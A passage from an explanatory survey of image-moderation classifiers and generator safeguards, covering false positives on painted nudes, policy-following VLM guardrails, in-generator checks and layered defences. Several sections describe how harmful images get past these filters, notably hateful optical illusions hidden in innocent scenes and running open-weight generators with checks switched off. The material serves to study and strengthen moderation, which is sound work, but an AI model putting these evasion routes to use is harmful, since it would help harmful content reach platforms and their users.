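| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art but also missed 28% of the pornography, so it flags nudity less often in general. NudeNet did better than OpenNSFW2 on all three sets.

The rates for censored art don't show how much contemporary art these classifiers would block in general. Platforms had already removed every work in that set, perhaps using similar software, so the set probably contains unusually many works that classifiers tend to flag. Realism may also have raised the rates, since 67% of the works are photographs or photorealistic drawings.

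The WikiArt results also suggest that OpenNSFW2 flags realistic nudes more often. It flagged 50.8% of the female nudes from before 1800 but 20.6% of those made since 2000. Earlier painters generally depicted bodies more realistically, which would explain the difference if the classifier responds to photographic skin texture. However, Riccio and colleagues didn't measure realism.

All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, compared with 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. Serebriakova's rate is about eight times the average for the collection, which is far too high to be chance. The researchers take this as evidence that some styles are more likely to be censored, but the poses and settings each painter chose could also explain the difference.

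The three classifiers disagreed on 1,171 (37%) of the WikiArt nudes. All three passed 1,921 of the others and flagged the remaining 81. Whether a platform blocks a particular painting can therefore depend on which classifier it uses.

Riccio and colleagues then trained all three classifiers further, using WikiArt nudes as safe examples and Reddit pornography as unsafe ones. Afterwards, the classifiers correctly classified more than 95% of new images from those two sources, but they classified only about 60% of the censored art as safe. OpenNSFW2 improved slightly on the censored art, from 52.1% to 57.9%, while NudeNet hardly changed and Private Detector fell from 78.5% to 57.9%.

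The researchers concluded that visual information may not be enough to tell this art from pornography. Another possible explanation is the training data. If the safe examples were mostly paintings and the unsafe ones mostly photographs, a classifier could label nearly all of them correctly by learning to tell paintings from photographs. This shortcut would fail on the censored set, which contains many photographs.

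Riccio and colleagues got better results with CLIP by comparing an image's embedding with the embeddings of ten phrases, such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Sexually Explicit Nudity". This method passed 84.7% of the censored art and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes. Part of the improvement may come from greater leniency, since the method missed 17.2% of the pornography and NudeNet missed only 4.2%. Riccio and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining images with text. But the phrases are the same for every picture, and the method uses no title, caption or artist's name. All its information about a particular work comes from the pixels, so the result counts against their conclusion that visual information is insufficient.

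None of these tests included paintings labelled pornographic, so a classifier that marked every painting as safe would have scored perfectly on the WikiArt nudes.

### What a lower threshold costs

An operator worried about missing harmful paintings can lower the classifier's threshold, but this also blocks more permitted images. Suppose a platform receives one million images, of which 1,000 are harmful.

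| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful images blocked | 900 | 950 |
| Harmful images missed | 100 | 50 |
| Permitted images blocked | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 3.1% |

The lower threshold halves the number of misses by catching 50 more harmful images, but it also blocks 19,980 more permitted ones, or about 400 for each extra catch. This is worthwhile only if missing a harmful image is at least 400 times as bad as blocking a permitted one. Many people would accept that trade-off for sexual fakes of real people, but few would for painted nudes. An operator should therefore set a separate threshold for each category if the classifier scores them separately.

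Human reviewers could correct the wrong blocks, but at 30 seconds per image, reviewing every blocked image would take about 258 hours at the lower threshold, compared with about 91 at the higher one.

The overall false positive rate also doesn't show whose images are wrongly blocked. Suppose 10,000 of the permitted images are painted nudes, and at the higher threshold the classifier flags them as often as OpenNSFW2 flagged the WikiArt nudes. It would then block 3,580 of them. Painted nudes would make up 1% of the uploads but 36% of the wrong blocks, and artists who paint nudes could lose about a third of their posts while few other users noticed a problem.

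Precision gets even worse where harmful images are rarer, as they probably are on most people's phones. If 10 in a million images were harmful, the classifier with the higher threshold would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged images would be harmful. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group that opposes proposals to scan images on phones, warns that false positives could censor innocent family photos, but doesn't estimate how many. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, has said it has no power to require scanning on devices.

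### Classifiers that take the policy as input

A VLM that takes a written policy could in principle serve both an operator who bans all nudity and one who allows it only in paintings. This only works if the model follows the policy when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

Piao and colleagues tested this with their five policies on about 60 pairs of unsafe pictures and edited safe versions. Some of the policies are deliberately odd. The strictest prohibits any image of a kiss but allows art showing a couple in a modest embrace. Another permits photographs of guns in museum exhibits that teach about war. QwenGuard, an existing image guardrail, flagged a picture of an old revolver on display even though its instructions included this exception. The researchers' own model, SafeGuard-VL, allowed the picture and gave the museum-like setting as a reason.

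Because one example is weak evidence, they also trained Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose VLM, under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, except for policy 1, where it shows accuracy. Policy 1 permits everything, so it has no unsafe images and F1 is meaningless.

| Training | Policy 1 (most permissive) | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 (strictest) |
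|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuned on policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on policy 5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The model fine-tuned on policy 1 learned to classify everything as safe, as one would expect when every training example has the same answer. The other results are milder than Piao and colleagues suggest. After training on policy 5, the model lost only 7 points on policy 1 and 1 point on policy 2, which they describe as severe drops, and it improved slightly on policies 3 and 4. Reinforcement learning caused less overfitting, but the model also learned less about the policy it was trained on.

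The F1 scores don't show which policies the model followed best, because F1 tends to be lower when fewer images are unsafe. The untrained model's 47.5% on policy 1 is easier to interpret because that policy permitted everything, so the model was wrong to call more than half of the images unsafe. A model like this might keep blocking painted nudes even after an operator wrote an exception for them.

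The best version of SafeGuard-VL, trained with reinforcement learning on edited pairs, scored 49.4 overall, compared with 48.7 for the model without safety training. On a test this small, a gap of under one point is no evidence of an improvement. QwenGuard scored 32.8, so safety training based on one set of rules may make a model worse at following others. Newer general-purpose VLMs may follow policies better than Qwen2.5-VL, which dates from 2025.

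Piao and colleagues also report a more encouraging result. Qwen2.5-VL often left the harmful details out of its image descriptions, so they had another model put the details back and trained Qwen2.5-VL on the corrected descriptions. Its F1 on UnsafeBench was then 67.0, compared with 53.2 after training without the corrections. Reinforcement learning with written policies raised it further to 72.2. Separating description from judgement should also help with art, since a model has to recognise a stabbing in a painting before it can decide whether an exception applies.

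Whether a classifier follows a new policy and whether it recognises harm in a new style are separate questions. Piao and colleagues' test addresses the first, and Qu and colleagues' repainting experiment the second. A combined test would show each scene in both forms under both kinds of policy. These would be the correct verdicts:

| | Policy covers all depictions | Policy exempts paintings |
|---|---|---|
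| Photograph of a stabbing | Block | Block |
| Painting of a stabbing | Block | Pass |

Suppose testers give a classifier a photo and a painting of a stabbing under two policies, one that blocks both images and one that exempts paintings. A classifier that can't recognise painted stabbings would pass the painting under both policies and get three of the four verdicts right. One that recognises the stabbing in both images but ignores the exemption would block everything and also get three right. Their accuracy is the same, but the first needs to get better at recognising stabbings in paintings and the second at following instructions. If testers used only the policy that exempts paintings, the first classifier would get every verdict right.

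### Where the law limits training data

Operators can decide how much an image's style matters for most content, but British law leaves them little choice when it comes to sexual images of children. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any indecent image of a child that appears to be a photograph, even if a computer made it, and a 2009 law covers certain drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images. Changing the style may therefore change which offence applies without making the image legal. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the lawyer Daniel Jackson points out that AI images increasingly fall between clearly artificial and photorealistic, so it can be uncertain which law applies.

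The UK government states in a factsheet about the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that creating, possessing or distributing such images is already illegal, including when AI made them. Developers therefore can't simply generate harmful examples in many styles, label them and keep them for training, as they can with violent images.

Training a generator to find the classifier's weaknesses could also expose a developer to prosecution. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of making or adapting a program to create these images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. A developer could avoid conviction by proving that the purpose was to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but few companies would want to rely on that defence in court.

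The law has also made it hard to test image generators. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office said the law either barred companies from testing whether their models could produce abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards failed.

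The Act tries to solve this by allowing the Secretary of State to make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for listed offences. These include offences involving adults, such as possessing extreme pornography and creating sexual fakes. The power came into force on 29 June 2026. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

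Parliament has to approve regulations under the power before the Secretary of State can authorise each tester. The Home Office left the details to regulations because it expects the technology and the list of testers to change. The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation and make breaking them an offence punishable by a fine.

This power would help developers of image generators more than developers of classifiers, because it covers testing whether a technology can be used to create prohibited material. A test of a complete image generator could also show whether its output filter stops such images. But a classifier that only checks uploads doesn't create anything, so testing it doesn't obviously fit the definition. The definition also doesn't mention collecting images to train a classifier.

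Platforms will soon have more need for such classifiers. Martin reports that Ofcom's final rules would require large platforms to detect previously unseen abuse material in publicly shared content. Platforms can't meet this requirement by matching uploads against known images. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

American and British law differ on AI-generated abuse images, as Gullon-Scott (2026) discusses in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*. A developer that works in several countries can't assume that data it may lawfully hold in one is lawful to hold in another.

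Researchers therefore usually use legal material, such as adult nudity, violence or ordinary objects, to study the effects of style. Qu and colleagues' ethics board approved UnsafeBench on the understanding that annotators would not see images that are illegal to view or own. A classifier's miss rate on painted adult nudity can suggest how it might perform on illegal material, but only if style affects both in a similar way. Researchers can't check this without the illegal images.

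An organisation that may lawfully hold such material could run a developer's classifier on it and return only the number of errors in each style, so the developer would learn the miss rates without receiving any images. The UK government says Britain's police database of known abuse images holds millions of files, but its factsheet doesn't give the share that are drawings or paintings. If few are, a test on that database could measure the miss rate accurately for photographs but not for other styles.

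## Defences that depend less on having seen the style

Some defences can still work when a developer has no harmful training images in a style, either because the style is new or because the law forbids collecting them. A VLM can describe a picture in words and apply the policy to the description. The operator of an image generator can check requests before generating a picture, or use a generator that never learned to draw the prohibited thing. Operators can also accept that some images will get through at first and focus on correcting the classifier quickly.

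### Describing the scene before judging it

A VLM moderator can decide in two steps, first describing the picture, for example as one man stabbing another, and then comparing the description with the written policy. A painted stabbing and a photographed one have nearly the same description, so the second step hardly depends on style. Policies also often define content without mentioning form. The definition of "porn" that Majumdar and colleagues gave their VLMs covers sexual activity and full-frontal nudity and doesn't specify a medium. Only the first step has to handle an unfamiliar style, and the VLM can use what it learned in pretraining to do so, even if its safety examples were all photographs. Piao and colleagues relied on the same separation when they trained SafeGuard-VL.

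This is a good reason to expect VLMs to handle new styles better, but published comparisons with smaller classifiers mostly measure overall accuracy. *SafeVision* reports that small VLMs often do worse than traditional classifiers, while large ones such as GPT-4o are too slow and expensive to screen images at scale. SafeVision itself, built on VLMs with 2 and 8 billion parameters, reached 91.3% accuracy, 15.5 points above GPT-4o, on a hand-labelled test of 2,863 images, about three quarters of them AI-generated. One of the 15 categories is adult cartoons, but the overall figure doesn't show how the model did on them.

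Safety training can also make a VLM worse at describing images. SafeVision argues that training on a single question and answer per image makes a VLM overfit to moderation and weakens its understanding of pictures, so it uses six per image. SafeVision also has a faster mode that returns only a label, with no explanation for a reviewer to check.

At about 0.3 seconds per image, one copy of SafeVision would take 347 days to check a hundred million images, and GPT-4o was more than 16 times slower. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) presents guardrails with 3 and 7 billion parameters that aim for a similar compromise between speed and accuracy. An operator can save more computing time by running a small classifier on every image and sending only the doubtful ones to the VLM. But a harmful painting that the small classifier scores at 0.05 would never reach the model that might have recognised it. Sending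 every image that looks painted or drawn to the VLM, whatever its score, would avoid most of this problem.

### Hateful illusions

In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a case where the description step fails almost completely. They used an image generator to make pictures of innocent scenes, such as a forest or a desert, in which the overall arrangement of shapes forms a slur or a hate symbol. They combined 62 messages with 30 scenes to make 1,860 images. Three annotators found a complete message in 1,571 of them. The annotators saw it immediately in 1,031, and in the other 540 only after the researchers blurred or shrank the picture.

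The researchers ran six classifiers and nine VLMs on the illusions and on plain images of the same messages. The table shows the share of images flagged by each of seven of these models.

| Model | Slurs and slogans, shown plainly | Symbols, shown plainly | Slurs and slogans in illusions | Symbols in illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
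| Google's SafeSearch | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| LLaVA-Next | 8.7% | 43.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

GPT-4o scored perfectly on the plain messages because the researchers had used it to choose them, dropping any that it didn't classify as hateful. Gemini 2 is a fairer comparison, and it did somewhat better than Q16, the best of the smaller classifiers.

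Every VLM failed on the illusions. Instructions to reason step by step helped LLaVA-Next, which then had the best result of any VLM, catching 10.2% of the slurs and 9.0% of the symbols. Q16 had higher figures, but it flagged 19% of the illusions with subtle messages and 23% to 26% of those with obvious ones, so it may mostly have been reacting to the scenes rather than the messages. Running it on the same scenes without a message would settle this.

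The VLMs usually missed the hidden messages, rather than seeing them and misapplying a rule. When asked to name the hidden message, GPT-4o got 5.6% of the slurs and 6.5% of the symbols right. Even when the message was a single digit, the best model named only 9.5% correctly. In one example, GPT-4o described a damaged building but not the large symbol the building formed.

Qu and colleagues blame the image encoders. Q16 and Stable Diffusion's filter both use CLIP's encoder, as do the VLMs LLaVA and CogVLM, and CLIP's embeddings grouped the illusions by scene, regardless of the message they contained. The captions in CLIP's training data mostly describe the obvious subject of a picture, so training did little to teach CLIP to recognise a second one. The researchers analysed only CLIP, so the explanation is less certain for GPT-4o and Gemini.

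Blurring the images and then evening out their contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. The models can evidently already recognise the symbols once the distracting detail is gone. But blurring can erase a small weapon or wound, so an operator would have to check both the original and the blurred version of every image. This doubles the computation and adds false positives. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless images before blurring and 3% after, checking both versions would wrongly flag between 3% and 4%.

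These detection rates are much too low to use as estimates for paintings. In an illusion, every small detail belongs to a harmless scene, whereas an oil painting of a stabbing contains no other scene for the model to detect instead. GPT-4o and Gemini 2 are also well behind current VLMs.

### Checks inside the generator

The operator of an image generator has access to the prompt and the half-finished image, which an upload filter does not. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system from Alibaba, uses both.

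InGuard first runs a small classifier on the prompt's embedding from the generator's own text encoder, and labels the request unsafe, risky or benign. It blocks unsafe requests and leaves benign ones alone. For risky ones, it weakens the parts of the embedding that point towards prohibited concepts. For example, suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the prohibited concept pointed in the direction (1, 0), and a word in the prompt had the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Removing the concept completely would leave (0, 0.8). InGuard blends this with the original embedding, removing more of the concept the more suspicious the word looks, so at 75% strength the result is (0.15, 0.8). On the five generators tested, this step turned 30% to 68% of the unsafe images from flagged prompts into safe ones.

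A second classifier checks the picture about halfway through generation. These generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. If x₀ is the noise and x₁ the finished picture in the generator's compressed format, the picture at time t (from 0 to 1) is

x_t = t × x₁ + (1 − t) × x₀

At each step, the generator predicts the direction v = x₁ − x₀. InGuard uses that prediction to estimate the finished picture early:

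x₁ ≈ x_t + (1 − t) × v

For example, if one number starts at 1 and should end at 5, it is 2.6 at t = 0.4, and v is 4. The estimate is 2.6 + 0.6 × 4 = 5. Real predictions of v are imperfect, so the estimate is a rough version of the picture, but the classifier's average F1 was only 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than that of a similar classifier on finished images. Stopping a request at this point saves at least half of the generation steps.

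The researchers compared InGuard with conventional checks on the prompt and the finished image, using 10,000 prompts.

| Generator | Safe, no checks | Safe, conventional checks | Safe, InGuard | Harmless requests disturbed, conventional | Harmless requests disturbed, InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
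| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

The safety rate counts a blocked request as safe, and about half of the requests would have produced a safe image without InGuard. Among those that would have produced an unsafe image, roughly 2.3% to 3.8% still did with InGuard. A quarter of the prompts were for one of five cartoon characters, such as SpongeBob, so the rates partly measure protection against copyright problems. The policy is also narrow on violence, since an image of a stabbing counts as unsafe only if blood is visible.

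The low disturbance rates need similar caution because they leave out requests whose prompt looked risky but whose image turned out safe. A request for a painting of a bloodless battle can fall into this group, so InGuard could block it without affecting the reported rate. The group may be large, because the prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of the requests that would have produced safe images.

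The prompt check should carry over to new styles much better than the check on the half-finished picture, as with conventional checks. But if a prompt produces a harmful image without naming the harm, only the check on the half-finished picture can stop it. Wang and colleagues built their training and test prompts with the same process, so their results apply only to styles like those in the training data.

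InGuard protects a generator only if the operator runs it. It leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so anyone who runs an open-weight generator on their own computer can omit the checks. Qu and colleagues made their illusions with Stable Diffusion's built-in filter switched off, although it would have blocked only 3.0% of them. A social network can't use InGuard on uploads either, because it receives the finished picture without the prompt or the intermediate steps.

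### Limiting what a generator can draw

A generator that never learned what a handgun looks like can't draw one in any style, so nobody has to recognise an engraved handgun in its output. Developers usually achieve this by filtering the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2. But a generator also learns about light, shadow and composition from photographs of handguns, so removing them makes it worse at drawing other things.

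Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, tried to keep that information while isolating the restricted concept. They split each caption in two. For a picture of a dark rifle on sand, one caption names only the rifle, and the other describes a dark object on sand. The generator processes the two captions with separate sets of attention weights, which connect words to parts of the picture, and adds the results. After training, the developer removes the set that handled the restricted concepts.

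In a toy version, the generator was trained on thick and thin examples of the restricted digits 5 to 9 but only thin examples of 0 to 4. With the restricted weights removed, it no longer drew a 9, a restricted concept, but it kept the attribute of thickness and could draw a thick 4, which was not in its training data.

The largest test used CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned web images. The 11 restricted categories included firearms, bladed weapons and cartoon characters, as well as harmless things such as dogs and denim. A VLM tagged 38% of the collection as restricted. For each category, the researchers then wrote 500 prompts that placed it in contexts held out from the permitted training data. The last two columns measure how well the generator follows permitted prompts.

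| Training | Restricted concept drawn | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 56.42% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Restricted images removed | 5.87% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Restricted concepts in removable weights | 13.29% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

The removable weights recovered about 61% of the lost quality on one benchmark and 29% on the other, but the generator drew restricted concepts more than twice as often as with filtered data. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 45% for the filtered version. Both versions would still need an output filter. The true rates of restricted images may be higher because the VLM judging the pictures was instructed to reject malformed ones, so a recognisable but badly drawn pistol could count as a success for the method.

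The held-out contexts are the closest this study comes to a test of new styles, but context and style aren't the same. The categories also exclude nudity and gore, and are mostly things rather than actions such as stabbing. A generator that can draw people, kitchen knives and red paint can already draw most elements of a stabbing scene, and the method is designed to keep such elements available for new combinations.

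Tagging can also be less accurate for some styles. Suppose a collection has 9,000 photographs and 1,000 paintings of firearms, and the tagger misses 2% of the photographs and 30% of the paintings. The "permitted" data would then contain 180 photographs and 300 paintings of firearms. The share of paintings among the firearm images would rise from 10% in the collection to over 60% in the data the generator is trained on, so the generator might produce painted guns better than photographed ones.

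If the developer publishes the model without the restricted weights, the protection stays with it, which InGuard's checks cannot guarantee. But someone with the published model could probably teach it a restricted concept again from new pictures. The developer also has to choose the restricted concepts before training. For concepts added later, the researchers tested four existing methods on a smaller task. The method that best balanced safety and quality still let the generator draw 7% of the restricted classes. It also cut the score for how well permitted pictures matched their prompts from 0.68 to 0.31, while the generator with removable weights scored 0.63.

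### Updating quickly

An operator can also react to a new style instead of predicting it, which means letting the first few images get through. Staff have to notice the style, label some examples, use an image generator to expand them into a larger training set, and retrain the classifier.

Noticing a new style may take longer than retraining the classifier on it. Suppose a platform passes a million images a day, 100 of which are harmful engravings that the classifier missed. If reviewers check 1,000 passed images a day at random, they will find one of these engravings every ten days on average. If retraining takes another two days, about 1,200 engravings will have got through. Checking 10,000 a day would reduce this to about 300. User reports could help too, but people who share hateful memes with each other are unlikely to report them.

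*Rapid Response* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) studies rapid updating for text, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work on images. The other remedy Qu and colleagues tried for hateful illusions gives some idea of the retraining step. They added about 1,500 harmless illusions, which hid digits or everyday objects, as permitted examples. They then trained CLIP-based classifiers on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest.

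| Part of the classifier that changed | Accuracy with a new scoring head | Accuracy with learned text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Only the added part | 62.2% | 63.7% |
| The added part and CLIP's encoder | 82.3% | 93.8% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so retraining only the added part, the update that takes the least compute, achieved little. It may work better for paintings if CLIP's embeddings already capture what they show. The 93.8% is also probably optimistic, because the hateful images contain only 62 messages and 30 scenes. Unless the researchers kept them apart, most test images would have a message and a scene that also appear in the training images.

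Making the training images need not take long. In the InGuard experiments, each image took 5 to 28 seconds, so 5,000 would take 7 to 39 hours on one graphics processor. On one generator, a detector trained on 5,000 images had an average F1 of 90.2, and one trained on 50,000 had 92.9. These detectors were learning the whole task rather than a single new style, but the small difference suggests that an operator doesn't need to wait for a dataset as large as 50,000 images.

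An operator using a VLM can add a new category to the written policy instead of retraining the model, as *SafeVision* allows. This takes minutes, but it only helps if the model can already recognise the content. One of the three instructions in the illusion study told the VLMs that the picture contained an optical illusion and asked them to look for disguised letters or symbols. Averaged over all three, no VLM caught more than 5% of the slurs or symbols.

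### Watching accounts instead of images

Monitoring a user's requests over time may reveal their intent even if the filter misses an image, for example when they request the same stabbing in twenty styles. OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring against biological misuse of its image generator. Automated reasoning models and human reviewers look for continuing misuse, using the image safety model's verdicts among other signals.

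Counting blocked requests is a simple way to find such accounts, but it treats artists unfairly. Suppose an operator investigates any account with at least 5 blocks in 20 requests. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of an ordinary user's requests, independently of each other, the chance of an investigation is about 1 in 730,000. If it blocks 35.8% of the requests from a painter of nudes, the rate at which OpenNSFW2 flagged the WikiArt nudes, the chance is about 90%. A person should therefore look at the images before the operator suspends anyone. Counting how often an account requests the same prohibited scene, whether or not the filter blocked it, would also catch people who have already found a style that gets past the filter.

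### Whether the layers fail together

Operators usually combine several defences, and the benefit depends on whether the defences miss the same images. The two checks in ChatGPT Images 2.0 together missed 3.9% of violations, compared with the 2.9% expected if their failures were independent. The overlap can be much larger in a particular style than it is on average.

Suppose two image classifiers each miss 5% of harmful images in most styles and 60% of harmful engravings, and 2% of harmful images are engravings. Each has an average miss rate of 6.1%, so independent failures would mean that both miss 0.061 × 0.061, or 0.37%. But even if the classifiers fail independently within each style, the share that both miss is

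0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.97%

and three quarters of those images are engravings. If the two classifiers also miss exactly the same engravings, the figure rises to 1.45%.

Sharing an encoder makes such an overlap likely. An operator who combined Stable Diffusion's filter, Q16 and LLaVA would have three layers that all rely on CLIP, and hateful illusions would get past most or all of them. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, one safety model checks both the images users supply and the finished results. If a user uploads an engraving and asks for a harmless-sounding edit, both image checks depend on that model recognising what the engraving shows. Account monitoring for biological misuse also partly depends on it.

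Layers with different designs can still share a labeller. Qwen3.7-Plus, a VLM, labelled the prompts and images for both InGuard's prompt classifier and its picture classifier. It also labelled the test data, so a style that it misreads could weaken the picture classifier without lowering the measured safety rate. The researchers checked about 1,000 labelled images by hand and found the labels more than 98% accurate, which is reassuring for common styles. But a labeller that missed 10 of 20 harmful engravings among 1,000 images, and got everything else right, would still be 99% accurate. Sundara Rajan and colleagues likewise used Qwen models to tag their training data and to judge the results.

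Using several labellers doesn't necessarily help. For its initial training set, SafeVision kept a harmful image only if four VLMs all agreed on its category. If each VLM independently recognised 95% of harmful photographs and 70% of harmful engravings, all four would agree on 81% of the photographs but only 24% of the engravings. The remaining labels would be clean, but the filter would discard most of the engravings, the style for which training examples are most needed.

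Testers can measure how much the layers' misses overlap by running every layer on the same human-labelled scenes in each style. Suppose two classifiers each miss 120 of 400 harmful engravings. If their failures were independent, about 36 engravings would get past both. If 110 do, the second classifier catches only 10 of the 120 that the first missed. A third image classifier with the same encoder would probably add just as little. The operator would do better with a check that uses other information, such as the prompt. A social network can use the text of the post, the history of the account and reports from people who have seen the image.
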